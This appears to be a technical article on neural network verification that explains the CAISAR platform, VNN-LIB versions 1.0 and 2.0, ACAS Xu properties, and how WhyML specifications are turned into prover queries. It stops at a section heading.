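# Prover-agnostic platforms for neural network verification: CAISAR and its alternatives

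## Networks, properties and provers: why a common platform was wanted

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only a sample. Programs called provers search for these proofs. A prover-agnostic platform lets the user state a property of a network once, then translates it for each of several provers, runs them and reports their results. The French research institute CEA-List develops one such platform, CAISAR (Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Safety and Robustness), as open-source software. DNNV and Vehicle are two others, with different designs.

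### Networks and properties

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed function f that takes a vector of numbers and returns another vector. The input might hold the brightness of each pixel in an image and the output one score per possible label, in which case the network's decision is the label with the highest score. Most networks compute f in layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Here is a tiny network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and scores for two labels, A and B:

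h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)  
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  
A = h₁  
B = h₂ + 0.45

At the input (0.6, 0.4), A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.65, so the decision is A.

Engineers commonly store networks in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a file format that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other training frameworks support. An ONNX file describes a graph without cycles, whose nodes are operators and whose edges carry tensors (arrays of numbers) from one operator to the next. The tiny network needs three nodes: a matrix multiplication that also adds constants (Gemm), a Relu, and a second Gemm. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) counted 193 operators in the standard.

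A property is a statement about what f returns for every input in some set. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022), in *CAISAR*, write it as

for all x in X: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x), x)

where X is the space of possible inputs, P is the condition that marks out the inputs of interest and Q is the condition that the output must meet. Testing can refute such a statement with a single failure. It can hardly ever establish one, because P usually admits far more inputs than any machine could run.

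Researchers have concentrated on one property above all, local robustness: the decision stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given input. For an input x and a distance ε, Alberti and colleagues define it as

for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

f is the network's decision rather than its raw scores, and ‖·‖ measures distance, often as the largest change to any single input. Part of the appeal is that we can require a slight change in brightness not to change the label, even though nobody can specify, pixel by pixel, what makes an image a picture of a stop sign.

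The tiny network is locally robust at x = (0.6, 0.4) for ε = 0.1. In this range, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Neither sum falls below zero there, so the ReLUs change nothing and A − B equals 2x₂ − 0.45, which is at least 0.15. The network is not locally robust at this point for ε = 0.2, because the range then includes the input (0.6, 0.2), where A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.85.

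### How provers work

Nobody can do this algebra by hand for thousands of ReLUs. The automatic method that takes the least computation is bound propagation, which starts from the ranges of the inputs and computes a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. With ε = 0.1, it finds that A is at least 0.8 and B at most 0.85. These ranges overlap, so the method cannot rule out a win for B, although no input in the square makes B win. The ranges are too wide because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as independent when both depend on the same x₁ and x₂. Branch and bound tightens them by splitting the problem into pieces and bounding each one. If the square is cut at x₁ = 0.6, A is at least 0.8 and B at most 0.75 in the left half, and A is at least 0.9 and B at most 0.85 in the right half. A wins in both halves, which completes the proof. PyRAT, a prover that also comes from CEA-List, uses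 a similar method, with tighter shapes than plain ranges and a score for choosing which input to cut first.

Constraint solving looks for an input that satisfies P and violates Q. If none exists, the property holds. The weighted sums are linear, and standard linear programming handles them well. The ReLUs are harder because each one is a choice between two cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on earlier solvers. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) handled networks about an order of magnitude larger. According to the summary in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), its solver temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency during the search, and splits into cases only when necessary. It would never need to split in the tiny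 network with ε = 0.1, because neither sum changes sign within the square. The prover Marabou uses a similar modified simplex algorithm.

### What a verdict establishes

A prover is sound if every property it declares Valid holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts. Bound propagation on its own is sound but incomplete, as the overlapping ranges showed. *DeepSafe* (2017) classes Reluplex as both sound and complete, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues class Marabou as complete. Anyone who relies on a proof needs soundness. Completeness matters mainly to users waiting for an answer, and even a complete prover can take too long to give one.

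CAISAR reports one of five verdicts: Valid, Invalid, Unknown, Timeout or Failure.

Valid means that the prover has ruled out violations everywhere in the input set, but not outside it. The verdict depends on the prover being sound and the property being translated correctly. Even a prover that is sound in theory can be wrong about the running program. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) notes that provers often treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the deployed network computes in floating point, with rounding. It adds that ONNX has no formal semantics, so there is no official mathematical definition against which to check a prover's reading of a file. (A working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of ONNX, but by 2026 it had announced no release date.) A Valid verdict can also be vacuous. If a user writes a distance in feet where the network expects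 a number between −0.5 and 0.7, no permitted input satisfies P, so the implication holds trivially and even a perfectly sound prover returns Valid.

An Invalid verdict requires less trust in the prover than a Valid one when it comes with a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on that input and check the output. If the output violates the property, the property is false, whatever bugs the prover may have. If it does not, something went wrong in the prover, the translation or the arithmetic, and the property remains undecided. Even a confirmed counterexample does not show how many other inputs fail or how likely they are to occur in service.

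The remaining verdicts leave open whether the property holds. Unknown means that the prover stopped without an answer, typically because its bounds were too loose. Timeout depends on the time limit and the machine as well as on the problem. Failure means that the process broke down, usually inside the prover.

### ACAS Xu, the standard example

ACAS Xu is the unmanned-aircraft version of a next-generation airborne collision avoidance system. It tracks the position and speed of another aircraft, the intruder, relative to its own, the ownship, and advises whether to turn. Katz and colleagues evaluated Reluplex on an early prototype made of 45 networks, each with 8 layers and 300 ReLU nodes. Two of the system's seven state variables, the time until vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which network applies. The other five, which are the network's inputs, are the distance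 and angle to the intruder, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right), and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties for these networks, and *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a chapter of CAISAR's manual, states two of them. Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. If the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the ownship's speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's is at most 60, then the score for clear of conflict must be at most 1,500. Property 3 covers an intruder that is close, directly ahead and approaching, and requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score. An aviation engineer might write either requirement, which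 is rarely true of properties of image classifiers. But these networks are small, with five inputs and a few hundred ReLUs, so a prover's success on them is weak evidence that it can handle a large one.

### Many provers, one user

By 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues counted more than 20 tools that research groups had produced, upgraded or abandoned in less than five years. Some read ONNX files, while others read NNet files or those of a particular training framework. Their methods included mixed-integer linear programming, abstract interpretation (reasoning with over-approximations, of which ranges are the simplest) and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the type of constraint solving that Reluplex uses. Users may have to remodel a problem when they switch methods, and the answers may not be directly comparable. The tools also accept different networks. For example, Marabou rejects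 the ONNX operator Concat, which joins two tensors.

Speed does not settle the choice of prover either. In tests by Alberti and colleagues, PyRAT proved ACAS Xu property 6 in 156 seconds and Marabou in 558, but on property 5 Marabou took 102 seconds and PyRAT ran out of time. A third prover, nnenum, was faster than both, taking 7 seconds on property 6 and 4 on property 5. The gap can be much larger with a specialised prover. SAVer, which verifies support vector machines (an older kind of classifier), checked robustness in about 45 milliseconds per instance, while PyRAT, running through CAISAR, took about 20 seconds. But SAVer can check only robustness, and its development seems to have stopped.

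A yearly competition, VNN-COMP, has removed part of the difficulty by requiring ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB, a common exchange format, for queries, and by running all the tools on comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, 16 regular and 9 extended. The seventh edition took place in Lisbon in 2026, and one of CAISAR's developers, Julien Girard-Satabin, co-wrote its report, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The results are a good guide to what each prover can do when its developers have set the parameters, but they are less useful to someone with a different network, a different property and no such help. Roy and colleagues also note that provers implemented mutually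 incompatible variants of VNN-LIB 1.0, so even the shared format did not make the tools interchangeable.

### The precedent of Why3

CAISAR's developers took their model from the verification of ordinary software. According to the foreword of the Why3 (2018) manual, Why3 is a platform for deductive program verification, whose language for specification and programming is WhyML. A programmer writes a program together with the conditions that must hold before and after it runs. Why3 derives logical goals from these, and if all the goals hold, the program meets its specification. It then adapts the goals for many automated and interactive provers and sends them out. Alberti and colleagues describe a progression in software verification from tools that could verify simple properties to platforms like Why3 that break complex properties down and distribute the parts. They argue that machine learning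 has completed the first stage, and CAISAR is meant to be the second.

The analogy holds well for the upper half of such a platform, where CAISAR reuses Why3's language, transformations and machinery for running provers, but it is weaker lower down. Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried an existing analyser for C programs on simple neural network properties and found that it scaled badly; a naive Python tool built for networks soon outperformed it. The provers' input also differs. An ordinary SMT query contains the whole problem in a language with fixed semantics, as Roy and colleagues observe, whereas a VNN-LIB query refers to a network in a separate file in ONNX, a format whose semantics are informal and change between versions. A platform for networks therefore has to manage both the query and the network and keep them consistent.

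The first public release of CAISAR, version 0.1, and the workshop paper by Girard-Satabin and colleagues both date from July 2022. The release notes in OCaml's *package caisar* (2025) describe the later versions. Version 1.0, of 8 December 2023, extended WhyML with vectors, datasets and the application of a model to an input. Before version 2.0, of June 2024, users could write properties of several networks at once, but the platform could not turn them into queries, according to CAISAR's release announcement. Version 4.0, of June 2025, made support vector machines available to all the supported provers. Alberti and colleagues presented a more mature version of the platform at the iFM conference in 2025, and version 5.0, of 19 December 2025, added robustness over a whole input domain. OCaml's *package caisar* page now lists version 6.0. CEA-List developed the platform within the French trusted-AI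 programme Confiance.ai, and CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* lists weld inspection at Renault among the platform's uses.

### One pass through a platform

The specification for property 1 on the first of the 45 ACAS Xu networks is a short WhyML file that names the ONNX file, sets limits on the five inputs and states a goal about the first output. In the manual's version, the limit on that output is about 3.99 instead of 1,500 because the network works on rescaled, or normalised, numbers. The user then starts CAISAR with the name of a prover and a time limit of ten minutes.

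CAISAR first interprets the specification. It loads the network, evaluates every expression it can compute in advance, and replaces "for all vectors of length 5" with five numerical variables. Next it rewrites whatever the chosen prover cannot accept. For Marabou, which searches for violations, it negates the goal. If the goal contains an "or" that Marabou does not support, as in property 3, CAISAR splits it into several queries. It can also move arithmetic from the specification into the network's graph. A component called a printer then translates the result into the prover's input format, which for nnenum is VNN-LIB. Why3's machinery runs the prover as a separate program, and CAISAR reads the output, combines the answers if the goal was split, and prints a verdict.

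In CAISAR's manual, nnenum returned Valid for property 1, while Marabou timed out on the same file with the same time limit.

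## What VNN-LIB can express, in versions 1.0 and 2.0

VNN-LIB is the exchange format that VNN-COMP requires for queries. CAISAR's specification language and its rivals are worth learning only if they can express something that VNN-LIB cannot, or express it more clearly. Researchers at the universities of Genoa and Sassari designed version 1.0 to describe the network in ONNX and the property in SMT-LIB, the common input language of SMT solvers. Version 2.0 followed in December 2025.

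### A query describes a counterexample

These are the assertions of a 1.0 query about the tiny network from the previous section, at the point (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.1:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.5))
(assert (<= X_0 0.7))
(assert (>= X_1 0.3))
(assert (<= X_1 0.5))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the two inputs, and Y_0 and Y_1 are the scores for labels A and B. The operator comes first in each bracket, so the last line means that A scores no more than B. The first four conditions confine the input to the square around (0.6, 0.4), and the fifth is the opposite of what the user wants. An input that meets all five is therefore a counterexample, and the prover searches for one. If it finds one, the query is satisfiable and the property is false. If none exists, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds, which CAISAR reports as Valid. This query is unsatisfiable because A leads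 by at least 0.15 everywhere in the square. With the wider bounds for ε = 0.2, the input (0.6, 0.2) would satisfy it.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the user has to negate the property by hand. If the user forgets and asserts that A scores more than B, the prover soon finds a harmless input such as (0.6, 0.4), and the result looks like a refutation. The same mistake is more dangerous with a network that chooses B everywhere in the square, because the query is then unsatisfiable, which looks like a proof.

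Even the paper that introduced the format, *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), does not follow the competition's convention. It writes a property as "for all x in Π, f(x) is in Σ", where Π and Σ are unions of bounded sets and Σ holds the safe outputs. Its example is an adaptive cruise control network that suggests an acceleration from the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. The output condition is −3 ≤ y₀ ≤ 1, the range of permitted accelerations. A VNN-COMP tool given this condition would search for a permitted acceleration, find one and report a violation. To use the example in the competition, one would have to assert that y₀ is below −3 or above 1.

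### The logical form

Ladner and colleagues give the form of a query in the competition's rules. In symbols, it is

there is an x such that (C₁(x) or … or Cₘ(x)) and (D₁(f(x)) or … or Dₙ(f(x)))

Each C is a conjunction of conditions on the inputs, usually the bounds of a box, and each D is a conjunction of conditions on the outputs. The property is the negation of the query:

for all x: (C₁(x) or … or Cₘ(x)) ⇒ (not D₁(f(x)) and … and not Dₙ(f(x)))

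With several Cs, one query can cover several boxes of inputs. Robustness needs several Ds as soon as there are more than two labels, because a win for any rival label is a violation. If the tiny network had a third label with score Y_2, the last line of the query would become:

```
(assert (or (<= Y_0 Y_1) (<= Y_0 Y_2)))
```

Alberti and colleagues give a narrower formula that contains only conjunctions. In it, every input in one box must lead to an output in another box, with one chosen score no higher than certain others. This is too narrow for actual use on either reading of its output part. If that part describes the required behaviour, the formula cannot express ACAS Xu property 3, which requires at least one other advisory to score lower than clear of conflict. If it describes the violation, the formula can express property 3 but not robustness among three or more labels in a single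 query. The competition's form can express both. Their other complaint about 1.0, that it cannot express properties of several networks, is correct.

Sources disagree about what arithmetic VNN-LIB 1.0 allows. Cordeiro and colleagues class it as a subset of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, which permits sums and multiplication by constants. But Ladner and colleagues say 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, while Roy and colleagues write that 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0. The answer probably depends on which parser is used.

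### Four faults in version 1.0

The first of four faults that Roy and colleagues find in 1.0 is the lack of a formal syntax. This led to the incompatible variants, because prover developers had no grammar to follow when they wrote their parsers. Stanley Bak's example parser for VNN-COMP partly filled the gap, and the early Python parser *vnnlib* aimed to accept everything that it accepted, and more. *TorchVNNLIB*, a program that converts queries into a faster binary format, recognises five common layouts, which cover about 90% of the files in circulation. The rest include nested conditions and non-standard operators.

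Demarchi and colleagues also allow an element of a multi-dimensional tensor to be written with either one index per dimension or a single running number. They call the running number row-major, meaning that it counts along each row in turn, but their formula counts down each column. In an array of two rows and three columns, the first element of the second row is X_3 by the description and X_1 by the formula. A parser that follows the description and one that follows the formula could therefore constrain different pixels of the same image, and neither would report an error.

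The second fault is that a query can refer to only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor. Many useful properties compare two networks, or two runs of the same one. To check these properties before version 2.0, users merged the networks into a single ONNX file. Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one deployed, and that a prover cannot reuse results from one copy of a network when it analyses the other.

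Several VNN-COMP benchmarks use networks that were modified or replaced to fit the format. LinearizeNN compares an aircraft taxiing controller with a linear approximation, which requires a condition linking inputs to outputs, so its network has an added connection that copies the inputs into the output. The ml4acopf benchmark concerns power flow, whose constraints involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has neither, so they are built into the network. A benchmark on database indexes replaces the original application's tree of small networks with one larger network trained for the purpose, so a proof about the replacement establishes nothing about the original tree.

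The third fault is the lack of numeric types. The constant 0.7 in the query above could mean the real number 0.7 or the nearest 32-bit floating-point number. More importantly, the file doesn't specify whether the prover should reason in real or floating-point arithmetic, so two provers can disagree near the boundary of a property even if neither has a bug.

Finally, 1.0 has no formal semantics, meaning no rule that turns a query into an exact mathematical problem. As a result, a query can have two readings, as in the cruise-control example. Nobody can prove that a prover solves the right problem, or that a platform such as CAISAR generates the right query from a specification. Proof certificates are also harder to check, since a checker needs an exact statement of what the certificate is supposed to prove.

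### Networks in version 2.0

Two master's students at the University of Western Australia, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, drafted version 2.0 with help from the original Italian team. Their supervisor, Daggitt, circulated the draft in July 2025, hoping the 2026 competition would adopt it (*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*, 2025). The final standard came out on 14 December.

After a line that gives the version of the format, a 2.0 query declares its networks and then states its assertions. The query for the tiny network becomes:

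```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.5))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.3))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.5))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The declaration gives the type and shape of each tensor but does not name an ONNX file. The user links f to a file when starting the prover, and the names X and Y need not appear in that file. Developers can therefore re-export a network with different internal names and keep the same query. But the query alone does not identify the network, so a record of a proof must also include the link.

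A network can now have several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a model that takes an image and ten numbers of metadata, and returns a bounding box and 1,000 scores. The prover matches the declared inputs and outputs to those in the ONNX file by order. A query can also constrain a hidden layer, such as the code passed from an encoder to a decoder. For hidden layers, the user must give the tensor's name in the ONNX file, so the query breaks if a new export changes that name.

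The largest gain is in comparing networks. Suppose that a user wants to show that A's score in the tiny network never falls when x₁ rises and x₂ stays the same. A counterexample to this is a pair of inputs, so the query needs two copies of the network:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
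  (declare-output W float32 [2]))

(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] W[0]))
```

The query is unsatisfiable because A is max(0, x₁ + x₂). "Equal-to f" means that f and g are the same model file, not just that they compute the same function. The user writes "isomorphic-to" instead for two networks with the same graph but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both phrases let a prover carry bounds over from one network to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency drastically, but they report no timings.

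### Numbers and meaning in version 2.0

Every tensor now has an element type, such as float32 or int32. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, even when converting one to the other would lose nothing, as with float16 to float32. This is awkward for quantisation, the conversion of a network to less precise numbers, which Roy and colleagues give as a use of "isomorphic-to". If quantisation changes the type of the outputs, a query cannot compare them directly with the original network's outputs.

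One way round this is the special type "real", although Roy and colleagues mainly intended it to address the mismatch between provers that reason over real numbers and programs that round, without declaring all such provers non-compliant. In 2.0, a user who writes "real" for every element type explicitly permits the prover to reason over the real numbers, and accepts that the result may be unsound for the program that runs. A user who writes float32 does not give this permission. The query therefore shows which kind of proof the user requested, but only the prover's design and testing can show whether it produces that kind.

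ONNX's semantics are informal and change over time, so Roy and colleagues needed another way to give queries an exact meaning. They define a "network theory", a list of everything that a network format must supply before a VNN-LIB query has a meaning. The list includes the number types and the values each can take, the function that a model computes at each of its nodes, and the behaviour of arithmetic and comparisons. Given a theory, a query means that there exist input tensors for which every assertion is true. Each version of ONNX's operator set has its own theory. If ONNX gains a new floating-point type, its theory changes but VNN-LIB stays the same.

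This makes the query exact but does not define what the network computes. Cordeiro and colleagues found that ONNX's documentation describes the convolution operator in a single sentence, with no formula, and that other entries refer the reader to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details. Two provers can therefore interpret a 2.0 query in the same way and still interpret the network differently.

Roy and colleagues also wrote the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, which checks that its syntax, types and semantics are consistent with each other. *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026) publicly archives this formalisation. Others could use it to prove that a platform's translation is correct, but it does not verify any existing prover or platform. For everyday use, there are parsers for C++, Python and Julia. Daggitt (2025) reports in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* that they are between 2 and 1,000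 times faster than those of some existing provers. The Python package, *VNN-LIB Python*, can also convert a query to the form that earlier competitions used.

The standard also defines a common command line for starting a prover and finding out what it supports. Because a prover can report limits, such as accepting only one network per query, developers can adopt 2.0 without implementing all of it. The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* installs each registered prover, records the features it reports, and lets users search for provers by the operators and arithmetic they need. The records contain self-reported features, not test results.

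### Adoption at VNN-COMP 2026

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition came in both versions. A tool that did not recognise a 2.0 construct fell back to the 1.0 file. In the extended track, four of the six benchmarks existed only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, both based on ACAS Xu.

These four benchmarks are the better test of adoption because tools could not fall back to version 1.0 on them. They contained 200 of the competition's 3,618 instances. Judging by the extended-track scores, at least five of the 13 tools solved some of these instances, including PyRAT, whose developers had added support for several inputs and networks. α,β-CROWN had the best score on all six benchmarks. SobolBox still read only 1.0, and the 2.0 parser in Agate, an early prototype, could not handle strict inequalities. Ladner and colleagues plan to move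 the competition entirely to 2.0 next year and to use the standard command line.

### What version 2.0 leaves out

Roy and colleagues intend VNN-LIB as a target for higher-level tools, so the grammar of version 2.0 is small. Assertions can use only "and", "or", six comparisons, addition, subtraction and multiplication, applied to constants and single elements of the declared tensors. The grammar still lacks sine and cosine, so the designers of ml4acopf would again have to build them into the network. Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add network derivatives and a standard format for proof certificates.

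The grammar also has no "not". To negate a requirement, users have to replace each comparison with its opposite, which works for real numbers but can fail in floating point. If an overflow turns a score into NaN ("not a number"), the usual rules make both A > B and A ≤ B false. The network then violates the requirement that A be greater than B, but a query that asserts A ≤ B misses the violation. To catch it, users can add "or a score differs from itself" to the query, since only NaN differs from itself.

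VNN-LIB has no quantifiers. Each query has a single implicit "there exists" over all the inputs, so an unsatisfiable query establishes a property of the form "for all inputs". A query cannot express a property that alternates the two, such as "for every position of the intruder in some region, there is a speed of the ownship at which the network advises clear of conflict". A counterexample would be a position at which every speed fails, and assertions about one position and one speed cannot describe that.

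A query cannot refer to a dataset either. To check robustness on 100 test images, a user has to generate 100 queries, or one very long one, with the pixel values copied in. The competition's safeNLP benchmark for sentence classifiers has 1,054 separate specifications. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, training sets can contain hundreds of millions of items, far too many to write out this way.

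Finally, VNN-LIB lacks named functions and reusable definitions. The query for the tiny network contains 0.5 and 0.7 but not 0.6 and 0.1, the numbers from which the user calculated them, so a reviewer who has only the query cannot check the calculation. Without definitions or loops, queries are also very long. In a version 1.0 example from Cordeiro and colleagues, robustness takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB for an image classifier with 792 inputs and ten labels. Version 2.0 declares the whole image in one line, but each bound must still refer to a single pixel by number. VGGNet16, an image classifier in the competition, has 150,528 inputs and so needs more than 300,000 bounds if every pixel can vary.

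VNN-LIB 2.0 has the same difficulty with units, because a query can name only a network's tensors and so has no variable for a distance in feet. Users must either convert every limit to the network's scale beforehand or repeat the conversion formula in each assertion that needs it.

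## CAISAR's specification language and its reduction to queries

CAISAR's users write properties in WhyML, which CAISAR extends with models, vectors and datasets. Unlike VNN-LIB, the language has quantifiers, named definitions and access to data. Most provers accept none of these, so CAISAR must eliminate them before calling a prover, in a stage its developers call interpretation.

### Additions to WhyML

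A specification consists of theories, which are named groups of definitions and goals. A theory can use the keyword `use` to import others, including Why3's own theories of integers and floating-point numbers. Why3 must handle every kind of program, but according to its manual, CAISAR assumes that programs consist mostly of arithmetic on vectors, with no conditionals and no loops that need invariants.

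The main addition is the model. In a specification, `read_model "tiny.onnx"` stands for the network in that file. If f is a model and x is a vector, `f @@ x` is the vector that f returns for x. Alberti and colleagues treat models as functions that are pure, meaning that running a model has no side effects, and abstract, meaning that WhyML contains no formula for what the model computes. The manual's entry for version 2.0, revised by Girard-Satabin, in *[doc] Updated doc to match 2.0 release*, refers to machine learning models in general because the same theory now covers support vector machines.

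A vector is a finite list of values. `x[i]` is the element at position i, counting from 0, and `length x` is the number of elements. Users can add and subtract vectors, use `map` to apply a function to every element, or use `forall_` to require that every element meet a condition. A dataset is a vector of pairs, each with a label and its features. `read_dataset` loads a dataset from a CSV file with the label in the first column.

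Predicates are named conditions with parameters, and they save a great deal of repetition. ACAS Xu property 3, for example, requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score. CAISAR's tutorial first defines what it means for one of five scores to be the lowest. With different names, the definition is:

```
predicate lowest (y: vector t) (k: int) =
  forall j: int. 0 <= j < 5 -> j <> k -> y[k] .<= y[j]
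```

The requirement on a network f is `not (lowest (f @@ x) 0)`. The tutorial checks two of the 45 networks with two goals that share this definition and differ only in the network.

WhyML also lets users attach a contract to a function. "Requires" introduces a condition on the function's arguments, and "ensures" introduces a condition on its result. A contract for ACAS Xu property 1 could look like this:

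```
let score (x: vector t) : t
  requires { has_length x 5 }
  requires { distant_and_slow x }
  ensures  { result .<= (1500.0:t) }
= (f @@ x)[0]
```

Why3 turns the contract into the goal that, for every x that meets both "requires" conditions, `(f @@ x)[0]` is at most 1,500. A user could write the same goal directly with "forall", but the contract is more convenient when the property also covers code around the network. Alberti and colleagues use a contract for property 1 because their function also converts the inputs from physical units to the network's scale.

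### What the types catch

WhyML is strongly typed, so Why3 rejects a file with type errors before any prover runs. This catches mistakes such as applying a network to a single number or passing an image where a predicate takes a label. Integers and floating-point numbers have different types and operators: `<=` compares integers, and `.<=` compares values of type `t`, the 64-bit floating-point numbers in these examples. A user who writes `x[0] <= 1` for a floating-point `x` gets an error message.

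The type of a vector specifies the type of its elements but not their number, so the type checker accepts a vector of two numbers as input to an ACAS Xu network, which needs five numbers. In CAISAR's source code, on the Frama-C server, the interpreter instead records how many inputs and outputs a network has. An early draft of the manual included the questions of what should happen when an index exceeds the length of a vector and when a user subtracts vectors of different lengths. Girard (2023), in *[doc] Spurious TODO removal*, deleted both questions without adding an answer.

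The operator `@@` takes a model and a vector of any element type, and returns a vector of the same type. The tutorial presents this as a convenience, because the operator then works for floating-point numbers, integers and strings. But the type checker therefore also accepts an image classifier applied to a vector of strings.

Mistakes about meaning are harder to catch. A distance in feet, a distance on the network's scale and the speeds of the two aircraft all have type t, so a user who swaps the speeds (positions 3 and 4 of the input) gets a well-typed property about the wrong aircraft. Labels are ordinary integers, and the robustness predicates in CAISAR's standard library constrain the scores only if the label lies in a range that the user declares. If a dataset numbers its labels from 1 to 10 and the user declares 0 to 9, every row with label 10 passes automatically.

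One of Alberti and colleagues' published example goals goes through a dataset row by row and names each row's label l, but it never uses l and instead requires the network to choose label 1 for every row. They may have intended this, since they refer to "a certain class". If the dataset contains other labels, however, a network that classifies every row correctly violates the property.

### A goal read line by line

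Alberti and colleagues give a goal that compares two networks, such as an original and a quantised version. With shorter names and the type annotations written out, it is:

```
goal equality_up_to_delta:
  let f = read_model "first.onnx" in
  let g = read_model "second.onnx" in
  let delta = (0.125:t) in
  forall x. has_length x 5 ->
    (forall i. 0 <= i < length x ->
       (0.0:t) .<= x[i] .<= (1.0:t)) ->
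    let y = f @@ x in
    let z = g @@ x in
    .- delta .<= y[0] .- z[0] .<= delta
```

After the goal's name, two lines load the networks and a third sets the tolerance. The tolerance is 0.125, or 1/8, which a computer can store exactly. It cannot store 0.01 exactly, and some of CAISAR's examples write out the nearest 64-bit number to more than 50 decimal places.

"Forall x" introduces an arbitrary input, and `has_length` fixes its length at five. Each arrow means "implies", so the parts before the arrows are conditions and the part after the last arrow is the requirement. The inner "forall" restricts each element, at positions 0 to 4, to the range from 0 to 1. The variables y and z are the two networks' outputs for the same x. The last line requires the first elements of y and z to differ by at most 0.125.

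Alberti and colleagues describe this as a limit on the difference between the output vectors, but the goal compares only their first elements. Two ACAS Xu networks could satisfy it by giving similar scores for clear of conflict and still disagree about the other four advisories. To cover all five, the user would replace 0 with j and quantify over every position j of the output. Even then, the networks might not make the same decision. If every score can move by 0.125, the difference between two scores can change by 0.25, so two scores that are 0.2 apart may switch order.

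A reader can find all this in ten lines, which is the main argument for a language of this kind. The language does not make the property easier to prove, and every prover Alberti and colleagues tried on the goal timed out.

### How interpretation works

CAISAR first reads the two ONNX files to get the number of inputs and outputs of each network. Its interpreter then takes the length of x from `has_length` and replaces the vector with one new variable per element, here x₀ to x₄. Since version 2.0, CAISAR explicitly requests the length condition if it is missing, according to OCaml's release notes.

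Once the length is known, the inner "forall" has only five cases. CAISAR writes out all five, which gives ten bounds. It also unfolds definitions, replacing each predicate with its body and each `let` name with the expression it stands for, and computes values where it can. An early test in Bobot's *[interpretation] Activate limited quantifications and unfolding of definitions* used a dataset with two items and a goal containing the expression "1 + size of the dataset", which the interpreter replaced with 3.

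The goal about the two networks has now become

for all x₀, …, x₄: (0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1 and … and 0 ≤ x₄ ≤ 1) ⇒ −0.125 ≤ f(x₀, …, x₄)₀ − g(x₀, …, x₄)₀ ≤ 0.125

where the final subscript 0 picks out the first output. The only quantifier left is the outer "for all", which disappears when CAISAR negates the goal. A violation is a difference below −0.125 or above 0.125. For a prover that does not support "or", this makes two queries. Provers that accept only one network also need f and g in a single file, which CAISAR has to build.

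Datasets work the same way as vectors. Bobot's test also contained a goal requiring every item of the dataset to be robust, and the interpreter turned it into "item 0 is robust and item 1 is robust". CAISAR's *Test interpret on dataset* shows an intermediate stage for a longer goal. The named predicates are gone and the condition 0 ≤ l has become "0 < l or 0 = l", but the goal still contains a quantifier over a whole image. The code that replaces the image with separate variables came later.

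The standard library's test, from around the time of version 1.0, continues as far as the queries. It checks a network with five inputs and five labels on two rows of data, with ε = 0.01. The first row has label 1, and its third feature is 0.784313725. In the resulting query, two assertions keep the third input between 0 and 1, and two more keep it between about 0.7743 and 0.7943. The other four inputs also have four bounds each, which makes 20. The query ends with one comparison between outputs:

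```
(assert (>= Y_0 Y_1))
```

This query is for an input on which label 0 scores at least as high as the correct label, 1. CAISAR generates separate queries for labels 2, 3 and 4, so each row needs four queries and the two-row dataset needs eight.

The query's comparison differs slightly from the goal's. The library's predicate requires the correct label to score at least as high as its rivals, so only a strictly higher rival violates it. The query also counts a tie as a violation because, according to the manual, CAISAR treats strict inequalities as non-strict for provers that do not support them. A Valid verdict is still justified, since the prover has ruled out ties as well as defeats, but an Invalid verdict could be a false alarm caused by a tie. The effect would be the opposite for a prover that takes the requirement itself instead of its negation. If the requirement were a strict win,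 that prover might accept a tie, and a Valid verdict would be wrong.

### One hundred images in numbers

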